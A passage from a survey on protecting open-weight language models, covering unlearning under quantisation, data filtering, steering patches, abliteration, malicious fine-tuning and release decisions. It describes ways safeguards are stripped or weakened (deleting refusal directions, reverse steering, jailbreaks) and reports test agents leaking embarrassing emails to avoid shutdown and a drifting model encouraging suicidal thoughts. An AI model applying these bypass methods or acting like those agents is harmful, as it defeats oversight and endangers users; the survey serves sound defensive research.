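Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured how quantisation affects unlearning in models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with methods designed to keep them useful retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before 4-bit quantisation and 83% after it. Quantisation to 8 bits made little difference. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found the worst failures at 4 bits in tests on Llama-2-7B.

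Rounding adds no facts about Harry Potter, so the recovered knowledge had been suppressed. It is less clear how much this applies to dangerous knowledge, because the models had learned these texts by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. Zhang and colleagues tested RMU on the novels, and quantisation raised the model's score for word-for-word recall from 14.2 to 50.5. But RMU had reduced the model's score to zero on related questions it was meant to keep answering, and quantisation raised that score to 41.8. The test is therefore as much evidence that rounding repairs a broken model as that it recovers hidden text.

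Newer methods seem to have solved much of this problem, mostly by making changes large enough to survive rounding or by training the model to tolerate it. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to selected parts of the network. In one case, this cut word-for-word recall after 4-bit quantisation from 70.9 to 16.1. In another, it cut the model's truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a different approach, searching for weights that can shift slightly without bringing back the forgotten text.

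With the MASC method from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), word-for-word recall stayed low after quantisation to 4 bits, at 5.8 for news and 0.9 for books. Quantisation still raised the score for knowledge of the news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, compared with 54.3 without unlearning.

Two other methods from 2026 give more direct evidence on hazardous knowledge. After unlearning with *RA²* (2026), accuracy was 29.3% on WMDP biology and 27.3% on cybersecurity, and it stayed close to those levels when the model was quantised to 8 or 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery of the knowledge at either precision, although 4-bit quantisation made the model somewhat less useful. A deployer could reasonably expect unlearning of this kind to survive ordinary compression. Deliberate misuse is harder to withstand because fine-tuning, unlike rounding,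 can adjust the weights specifically to recover the answers.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can avoid the problem of suppression by ensuring the model never learns the material. Casper and colleagues report that filtering pretraining data has substantially reduced models' knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons, and that it makes open-weight models more resistant to attempts to teach them harmful behaviour from a few examples. Their review cites *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), among other studies. O'Brien is also an author of the review, so its assessment is not independent.

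O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in several stages, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A larger drawback was that their filter discarded many harmless documents. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter has failed, and then have to start again. A deployer who downloads a finished model cannot filter its training data.

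Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field. It has been less durable for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. One reason may be that someone misusing a model needs only a little text to teach it a narrow topic but a great deal to teach it a field. Cybersecurity is difficult to filter because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps with the knowledge needed to defend it.

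Filtering also cannot make a model permanently ignorant. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome. Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples may be enough to recover suppressed knowledge, but if filtering has kept the knowledge out of the model, a misuser has to find the dangerous material and train the model on it.

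The misuser may not even need to train a filtered model, because he could paste a technical document into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool. Filtering offers no protection against this if the model's general reasoning is good enough to use the information. RMU might do better, because it disrupts the activations for hazardous text from any source, but the misuser could remove the disruption first. A model's lack of knowledge therefore protects best when the information is hard to find, or when using it takes expertise that a document can't provide on its own.

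A model might also deduce missing facts from those it still has. If it has forgotten who someone's grandmother is but knows the person's mother and the mother's mother, it can work out the answer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with invented family trees and found that no current method could make even a single fact impossible to deduce while keeping the model useful. Filtering training data leaves a similar gap, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data. Removing enough ordinary biology to rule this out would also make the model bad at biology.

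### Starting again with a fresh network

Distillation is a possible compromise between editing a finished model and repeating its pretraining. The developer applies unlearning to one model, then trains a second, randomly initialized model to imitate the first model's outputs. The second model shares none of the first's weights, so knowledge that remains in the first model but never appears in its outputs has no obvious way to reach the second.

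How well distillation protects depends on how much of the forgotten knowledge the original model's outputs still contain. A model can refuse to answer and still give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, and a new network trained on those probabilities could learn the difference. Distillation also takes much more computing than RMU, which changes only three layers. Deeb and Roger's test would be a good way to check whether distillation removed the knowledge, because if it did, retraining the new network on some of the forgotten facts should not bring back the rest.

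### Larger models

Most of the evidence for suppression comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model that Thomson Reuters modified. Li and colleagues applied RMU to larger models but did not test them against the range of attacks that Łucki and colleagues later used. Suppression probably occurs in large models too, because neither changing a few layers nor making small weight changes depends on the size of the network. How quickly their knowledge would return is much less certain.

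Model size could matter more for filtering. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Wallace and colleagues that one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. This is OpenAI's family of open-weight models, which includes a version with about 120 billion parameters. The filtering may have failed because of how the developers did it, and companies often publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them. It is also unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. A model that learns more from each example could learn more from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses, and it might need fewer examples when someone who wants to misuse it tries to teach it the rest.

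## Do runtime patches protect open-weight models?

A runtime patch can protect people who use an open-weight model through someone else's server, but it gives no protection against anyone who runs their own copy, because they can leave the patch out. On a server, the best patches from 2026 resist some attacks much better than a written safety instruction. They also make models refuse more harmless requests, and some badly damage coding ability.

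### Watching a trait and correcting it

Much of this work builds on persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues explain in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) that researchers can extract one from a written description of the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the calculation as a difference in means. While the model answers, an operator can measure how strong the trait is by computing v·h, where v is the persona vector and h is the model's activation, or suppress the trait by subtracting a multiple of v from h. Only suppression can have side effects, because measuring the trait doesn't change the answer. Suppression could in principle correct a trait that fine-tuning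 has introduced, although Nadaf's deletion at inference removed only 36% of one model's misalignment.

The simplest patch is constant steering, which adds the same offset for every request. In the toy example, this made the model refuse the harmless request as well as the harmful one. Constant steering can also make answers less relevant. Across the 50 behaviours Bas and Novak tested, steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models given ordinary prompts instead.

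### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering adds the offset only when a detector fires:

h' = h + c·v if w·h > t, otherwise h' = h

Here w is a direction that tracks harmful requests and t is a threshold. Suppose w is the refusal direction from the toy example, t is 4 and c is 5. The harmful request, with a component of 7, moves from (5, 5) to (8, 9), and the harmless one stays at (2, 1). The patch now depends on the detector, so if a jailbreak changes the harmful request's activation to (2.5, 2.5), its component is 3.5, which is below t, and the patch does nothing.

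*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes four methods that vary when they intervene or how strongly. CAST checks the activations for a pattern before steering towards refusal, and SafeSwitch uses a trained classifier for the same purpose. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength to each request, using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. AlphaSteer learns a correction that depends on the input and is constrained to leave harmless requests almost unchanged.

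A patch can also search for the lowest steering strength that works. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier checks whether a request concerns shutting the model down. If it does, the system tries up to five steering strengths and keeps the weakest one that changes the response enough.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) applies the condition to each entry of the activation separately. It changes an entry only if that entry carries reliable information about the behaviour and its current value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one. The check takes about as much computing as adding the vector, so a selective patch need not be slow.

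### Keeping an activation in its normal range

Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, a patch that acts only when a model drifts from its usual assistant character. To measure this drift, they had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction, called the Assistant Axis, tracks how closely the model keeps to its assistant character.

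Models stayed near the assistant end of this axis in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away when a simulated user disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their consciousness. Models far from the assistant end gave harmful answers more often, though they did not always behave badly. In one conversation, a drifting Llama model encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

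If v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest component the patch allows, capping changes the activation to

h' = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) now represents this axis and τ is 4. The activation (5, 5) has a component of 7 along v, which is above τ, so the patch leaves it unchanged. The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2, so the patch adds 2v and moves it to (3.2, 2.6), where the component is 4.

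Lu and colleagues applied the cap at several neighbouring layers of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks that give the model a harmful character to play, the kind that capping should handle best. The cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, so about 40% remained. It did not lower scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on the same tests, then checked the choice only on individual conversations.

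The right threshold for a cap depends on what the model is doing. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the axis in Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. With a threshold set in English, the model's average ordinary activation fell below the cap in all 30 other languages. The patch would therefore alter normal answers in those languages, most strongly in the ones with the least text online. Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap to see whether these changes help or harm, and they relied on unchecked machine translation.

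### Constitutional adapters

The patches above all use directions that researchers measured. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained one instead. They first trained on harmful requests that a model had refused and others it had complied with, but the result generalised poorly to new jailbreaks. They then switched to about 18,000 synthetic documents based on Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The documents showed an AI giving advice in difficult situations or behaving well in a story, and none contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

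Training on any synthetic text also teaches a model the style of that text. To remove this effect, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second adapter on documents from a handbook about careful work that says nothing about values, and subtracted it from the first. They built a version that changes the weights and another that changes the activations:

W' = W + α(C − K)

h' = h + α(f_C(h) − f_K(h)), where f(h) = max(0, w·h + b)·v

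C and K are the low-rank changes learned from the constitution and the handbook, and α sets their strength. In the activation version, training fits w, b and v to each set of documents. Each f outputs zero until w·h + b is positive, so it works like conditional steering that turns on gradually. Either version has fewer than half a million parameters for a model with 4 billion.

The subtraction matters because the handbook adapter was harmful by itself. An automated attack that keeps rewriting its request succeeded 44% of the time against the unpatched model, but almost every time against the model with the handbook adapter. Applying the adapter in reverse also weakened the defences, so the gain from subtraction does not come simply from reversing a harmful adapter.

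The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B. The table compares the adapters with a written safety instruction and with constant steering along the refusal direction. The adapter figures are averages over three training runs.

| Test | No patch | Safety instruction | Refusal steering | Adapter on weights | Adapter on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks that succeed | 35% | 13% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
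| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeed | 97% | 93% | 90% | 67% | 67% |
| Agent leaks embarrassing information | 39% | 41% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 10% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Coding tasks passed | 46% | 44% | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Tool-use tasks passed | 78% | 77% | 77% | 64% | 65% |

The adapters' clearest advantage is against multi-turn jailbreaks, which build up to a harmful request over a conversation, but two thirds of those attacks still succeeded. Adapters also kept working in long conversations. When Lowet and Kurzeja put long passages from old books between the safety instruction and the attack, the instruction lost its effect and eventually did worse than no instruction. The adapters act on every token, so the added text made little difference to them.

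The evidence on misalignment is more mixed. In the leaking test, the model had simulated access to email and could release embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid shutdown. Both adapters almost eliminated leaks. But the activation version trained only on the handbook also cut leaks by about 24 points, and it lost 33 points on tool use. Some of the activation adapter's apparent gain may therefore be due to worse tool use. The weight version trained on the handbook did not reduce leaks, so more of the weight adapter's gain can be attributed to the constitution.

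An automated auditor also scored five other kinds of misaligned behaviour from 1 to 10. On average, the scores improved by about 3.1 points with the activation adapter, 2.0 with the weight adapter and 2.5 with plain refusal steering. A deployer concerned mainly about those behaviours could get much of the benefit from refusal steering, which is older and simpler.

Lowet and Kurzeja describe the side effects on refusals, coding and tool use as moderate. For coding, that seems to understate the loss, because the weight adapter nearly halved the pass rate while refusal steering lowered it by about two points. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics fell by less than five points with either adapter. The side effects also varied between training runs. The weight adapter raised wrongful refusals from 5% to between 12% and 40%, depending on the run, so deployers have to test the particular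 adapter they train.

The gains were generally smaller and less consistent in the other three models, from the Llama, Gemma and Nemotron families. With one type of adapter, the Llama model produced unusable answers on the agent tests. All four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger open-weight models.

### How much ability does steering cost?

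How much a patch damages a model's other abilities depends on the patch's strength. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, he chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the estimated loss on each of three ability tests within a limit. He then tested that setting on new questions.

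| Permitted loss on each test | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The behavioural effect usually carried over to the new questions. Most failures at the strictest limit came from lost ability, though Raj notes that small samples make a one-point limit hard to verify.

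A patch could pass these tests and still weaken other abilities. At the settings chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. Mathematics was not among the abilities Raj had protected. Deployers should therefore test a patch on the work their users do.

Steering also worked less well when the models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two options. Without steering, the average refusal score was 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering away from refusal lowered it to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. These differences are uncertain, with 24 prompts per model, but they are no evidence that a patch that strengthens refusal on multiple-choice questions will also strengthen it in conversation.

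### Harmless steering can weaken safeguards

A patch for an unrelated purpose can make a model less safe. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless examples to estimate two directions, one that made models more willing to answer harmless requests and one that made them write in JSON, a standard data format. On harmful requests with no jailbreak, the compliance direction raised attack success from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B, and the formatting direction raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B.

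Steering also made existing attacks stronger. An automated jailbreak succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance direction, and about 89% with the formatting direction. The attacker could send only text and had no control over the steering, so a provider can cause this problem by steering a model on its own server.

Xiong and colleagues found that both directions had the largest effect on the first few tokens of an answer, where a model usually begins a refusal, and that both moved harmful requests closer to harmless ones in activation space. In the toy model, suppose a developer adds 8 units of a formatting direction whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.4. The harmful request's refusal component falls by 3.2, from 7 to 3.8, which is below the threshold of 4, so the model answers.

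That explanation fits the results in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, where ordinary behavioural vectors raised attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points or lowered them by up to 50. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. In five of the six models, overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the success rate of a simple jailbreak. Within the Qwen family, the same overlap had a larger effect in larger models.

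Developers can reduce the problem by including harmful prompts when they estimate the direction, an approach with which Xiong and colleagues had some early success. They also advise developers to treat any steering vector as a behavioural patch and to attack the model with and without it, both before release and whenever the vector's strength or location changes.

### Who controls the software?

A company that runs a model on its own server exchanges text with its users. It can apply a patch to every request, replace it when a better one appears, and withdraw it if it causes harm. It can also raise the patch's strength for a user who keeps trying jailbreaks without changing other users' answers. Lowet and Kurzeja designed their adapters for this situation and did not test attackers who can inspect or change the adapter.

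An honest deployer who runs a downloaded model behind her own chatbot gets the full benefit of a patch. She can also choose directions and thresholds that suit her customers' languages and tasks. But the patch protects only the people who use her service, and a customer who wants the unpatched model can download it from the same place she did.

A careless deployer may lose or weaken the patch without noticing. If a developer publishes the weights with a separate file for activation capping, a company might load the weights into software that doesn't support capping. The model would still answer normally, so the company would have no sign that a safeguard was missing. Another company might keep the cap but use a threshold set for English when the model is running in Swahili, or add its own steering vector for formatting and accidentally weaken refusals. Nobody seems to have measured how often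 deployers keep a patch that comes with a model.

An embedded edit is a better default for careless deployers because it comes with the weights. A developer could add the weight version of a constitutional adapter to the model before release, since W + α(C − K) is also a weight matrix. This would fix the adapter's strength for everyone and expose it to later fine-tuning. Capping and the activation version of the adapter can't be embedded this way because each uses a minimum or maximum operation that no change to a single weight matrix can reproduce.

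A hostile deployer can leave the patch out. This takes even less effort than abliteration because the patch isn't in the original weights, so he has nothing to remove. If the developer has published the direction, he can also steer in the opposite direction. When Yoo and colleagues tested a jailbreak in nine languages, steering towards the assistant end cut the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. Without the patch, the only safeguards left are those in the weights, which he can attack with the methods in earlier sections.

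### After fine-tuning

A deployer who keeps the patch may still need to recompute it after fine-tuning. The patch depends on measurements of a particular set of weights, and training can change both the direction that represents a behaviour and its usual level. Suppose a model's ordinary answers have an assistant component of about 6, and the cap acts when the component falls below 4. If fine-tuning lowers the usual component to 3 without making the answers worse, the old cap will alter nearly every answer. If fine-tuning raises it to 9, the model can drift much further from its new usual level before the cap acts.

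Glass and colleagues recommend runtime steering over embedded edits wherever the deployer can apply it, because the direction can be recomputed. Later training can undo much of an embedded edit's effect. A deployer who steers at runtime can avoid this by fine-tuning first, then measuring the direction in the finished model and applying the patch. If she fine-tunes again, she can recompute the vector.

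The recommendation is sensible, but Glass and colleagues did not test a recomputed patch. If the behaviour no longer depends on any single direction after fine-tuning, a new difference in means might not yield a useful steering direction.

Some patches may not need recomputing. Lowet and Kurzeja trained most of their adapters on models that had only been pretrained, and these adapters still worked when applied unchanged to the finished chat versions. Adapters trained directly on the chat versions were not consistently better. But a deployer's later fine-tuning can differ a great deal from the developers' chat training, so the deployer would still have to repeat tests for refusals, jailbreaks and ordinary tasks after each round.

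## What follows for decisions to release model weights?

A developer who publishes a model's weights should expect somebody to remove its safeguards and share the result. The decision to release therefore depends more on what the model can do without its safeguards than on how often it refuses with them. OpenAI tested this before an open-weight release in 2025, and at least two other developers tested copies with the safeguards removed in 2026. There is still no agreement on how capable a model can be without safeguards before its developer should keep the weights private, or on how much risk the benefits of openness justify.

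### One stripped copy is enough

Edits that weaken refusal and edits that strengthen it use similar mathematics, but they spread differently. One person can remove a model's refusals and publish the new weights, so others can misuse the model without knowing how to make the edit. A protective edit or runtime patch that appears after release works only where the individual deployer chooses to install it.

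Suppose 5,000 people could strip a new model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so and publishing the result. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

Suppose also that 90% of deployers install a protective patch. A misuser can still use one of the services without it or download the stripped copy. These numbers are invented, but the outcome fits Young's finding that other people had already published stripped versions of nine of the ten models he studied.

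Developers cannot take back the original weights once they release them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would still work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility makes "every pre-release action all the more important".

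The argument from adoption applies to determined misuse. It is much weaker for accidents, because a patch protects the customers of each honest deployer who installs it, whatever other deployers do. It also doesn't apply in the same way to safeguards that the developer adds before release, since every official copy includes them. A developer has good reason to add these safeguards, but can't rely on fixing a dangerous model after release.

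### Skill, hardware and closed models

Even if many would-be attackers couldn't edit a model themselves, that offers little protection once someone else has published a copy with its safeguards removed. Attackers may still lack the expertise for the harmful task, such as laboratory work.

A lack of computing power is a better protection, at least for the largest models. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 600 gigabytes of graphics memory for even the compressed version, which means four or eight high-end data-centre processors, depending on the type. Few individuals own that much hardware, but the requirement does little to stop a well-funded group, which can rent it. A company could also host a stripped copy for anyone with an account.

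Another reply, that removing a model's safeguards makes it less capable, is true only of some methods. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed safeguards from Llama 3 models in several ways and had another model rate their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Deleting the refusal direction made almost no difference. Young's benchmark results were similar, so a developer should not count on this edit to make the model less capable.

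People also misuse closed models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of attackers using existing language models to write phishing messages and exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Attackers can also jailbreak a closed model or split a harmful task into requests that look safe. If a closed model already gives the same help, publishing an open one adds less risk.

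The provider of a closed model can look for misuse, block customers and change the safeguards. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model has no such central control. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Closed models are misused too, which is a reason to compare the two kinds of access carefully, but this does not make them equivalent.

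### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, proposed a way to measure how much danger a model's safeguards are holding back. They first estimate its effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge

The safety gap is this value for the stripped model minus the value for the original. A model that has extensive knowledge but always refuses scores zero until someone removes its refusals.

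To estimate the share of requests answered, the researchers generated 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated judge decided whether each model complied. To measure accuracy, they used the multiple-choice WMDP questions, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They compared original and stripped versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 500 million and 405 billion parameters.

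In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% in the largest. Stripping the models barely changed their accuracy. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while stripped ones answered up to 95%. At those rates, the smallest model's effective dangerous capability would rise from less than 0.03 to about 0.52, and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.81. An evaluator who tested only the originals would see almost no difference in effective dangerous capability between the smallest and largest models.

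The gap grew with size in both families. One would expect this if refusal training hides knowledge without removing it, since larger models have more knowledge to hide. The result for the largest Llama model comes from fine-tuning alone, because the researchers could not delete the direction on their hardware.

The measure probably understates how fast the danger grows with model size. Guessing on a four-option test gets 25% right, so a model that answers every request but knows nothing would still score 0.25. If we rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, 55% becomes 0.4 and 85% becomes 0.8. On that scale, the largest model has twice the tested knowledge of the smallest.

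The measure could also overstate the danger because it combines compliance on one set of questions with accuracy on another. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer dangerous questions less accurately than the harmless ones in the test.

The gap between a model's scores before and after stripping is a poor basis for a release decision, because a model with no safeguards has a gap of zero. Llama-3.3-70B complied with more dangerous requests than its relatives even before stripping, so its smaller gap does not mean it is safer. The stripped model's score is more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish the weights.

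### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning

A stripped model shows what an attacker could do without teaching the model anything. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also asked how much more dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b by training it further, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. They played this role using OpenAI's own training methods, first rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% while preserving the model's general ability. They then trained one version on biology with web search, and another on security puzzles with a computer terminal.

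They compared the results with those of three other open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that would not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model through jailbreaks. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could significantly help novices create known biological threats.

Removing refusals made a large difference in biology. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the approximate expert baseline. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that textbooks often omit, but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at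 that skill. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web search.

Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the security tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, which require chaining many steps together, every model failed without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or mismanaging time, which the extra security training did not fix.

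OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open models. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

The test used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have achieved more with the model. But the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

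The conclusion also depends on which attackers OpenAI considered. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the method before release and notes that the threat model left out groups with more resources. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and then publish the new weights. A misuser could download that model without the start-up's skill or money, so the argument from adoption applies to added capabilities as well as to missing refusals.

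METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out all the urgent ones except a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI tested the model, but not how close the model came to being too dangerous to release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published review, although METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

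### Small steps add up

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk than it had in earlier releases. Marginal risk is the danger that a new model adds to what people can already get. Considering it makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already public. But if each new open model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capability, ten releases raise the best open model's score by 20 points, even though each release adds little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this cumulative increase and recommend that developers consider absolute risk too.

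The 2025 results are also a poor guide to newer models. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws and written working exploits without human guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that advanced open models tend to trail closed ones by only several months. Deciding whether to release the weights of a model with similar skills would be much harder than it was for gpt-oss.

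### Stripped models tested in 2026

The clearest recent example of pre-release testing comes from Apertus 1.5, a Swiss family of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers abliterated their release candidates and tested the modified versions alongside the originals. The tests covered weapons, military knowledge, disinformation and child sexual abuse, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

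The abliterated models gave realistic-looking instructions for some indiscriminate weapons. But the testers judged that none of the instructions they examined were complete enough to follow at home or added to what was already on the web. The abliterated models were no more compliant with requests connected with child sexual abuse than other stripped models of the same size. The developers also gave early access to outside specialists, including a Swiss government laboratory for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and the safety team did not block the release.

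This is close to what the argument from adoption implies developers should do, because these developers assumed that someone would remove the refusals and tested what the model could do without them. But their tests were narrower than OpenAI's. They assumed a moderately skilled attacker who prompts the modified model at home, and they left out making biological or nuclear weapons because they judged that such a person could not get the equipment or materials. The developers consider this reasonable for a medium-sized model, but it would not be enough for a frontier one.

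Before releasing Inkling in July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab also tested versions of it with suppressed refusals. The lab ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case and gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The model card gives no scores for the versions with suppressed refusals, so readers have to take this conclusion on trust more than they do with gpt-oss.

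*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "be treated as a necessary step for open-weight release". It describes ordinary tests as a lower bound on what a model can do and tampering tests as a tighter upper bound. Even a tampering test can underestimate what a model can do, because a later attacker may have a better method.

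A developer whose model fails such a test has few good options. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested methods for removing a dangerous capability from a finished model. A method had to withstand both fine-tuning and abliteration and leave other skills intact, including nearby skills with legitimate uses. None met all these conditions. The experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, so they don't rule out success with a particular hazard. Still, a developer should not plan on repairing the model after a bad result. Retraining it on different data, restricting access or keeping the weights private would be safer.

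### Judging the stripped model

On one view, developers should decide whether to release a model's weights by evaluating the model with its safeguards removed. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier safety tests because "they study the *released* version of the model", which an attacker can change. Dombrowski and colleagues likewise argue that "evaluating models with safeguards is misleading" as a way to estimate the harm malicious users could do.

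This position does not depend on any safeguard surviving, which is its great strength given how many have failed. It could also favour openness, because a model that can do little harm without refusals is safe to publish even if anyone can remove them in an afternoon.

The difficulty is deciding how much capability is too much. Developers can choose their own thresholds and keep them private, as OpenAI did, and they have a commercial interest in where those thresholds fall. Interpreting a score on a biology test also requires judging who would use the model and what else they would need to cause harm, so two developers could agree on a stripped model's scores and still disagree about publishing it.

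### Releasing in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for degrees of openness, based on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety" instead of ideology or commercial pressure. Most models could remain fully open. A model that passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value might be released only to vetted researchers, as some medical databases do with sensitive records. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that prevents them from taking the weights.

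They use an example from 2025 to show why companies need shared standards. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for weapons, while DeepSeek published a version of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks of general ability. These don't measure danger directly, but the comparison shows how little one company's caution can achieve if another publishes a similar model.

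Thinking Machines Lab supports a version of this approach in which a developer widens access step by step, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. A developer might begin with monitored access over the internet, then offer fine-tuning on its own servers, and later publish the weights if the evidence allows. Defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have their own copies.

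Tiered access works best while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If vetted researchers receive copies, one leak has the same effect as a full release. A sandbox avoids that problem, but researchers could study refusal directions there only if they could read and change activations. Hoscilowicz discusses the alternative of distributing encrypted models that people can run but not easily alter. The necessary encryption methods are still far too slow for large models.

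Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to release in any open tier, even though withholding them would leave most of the world without access.

### Releasing openly

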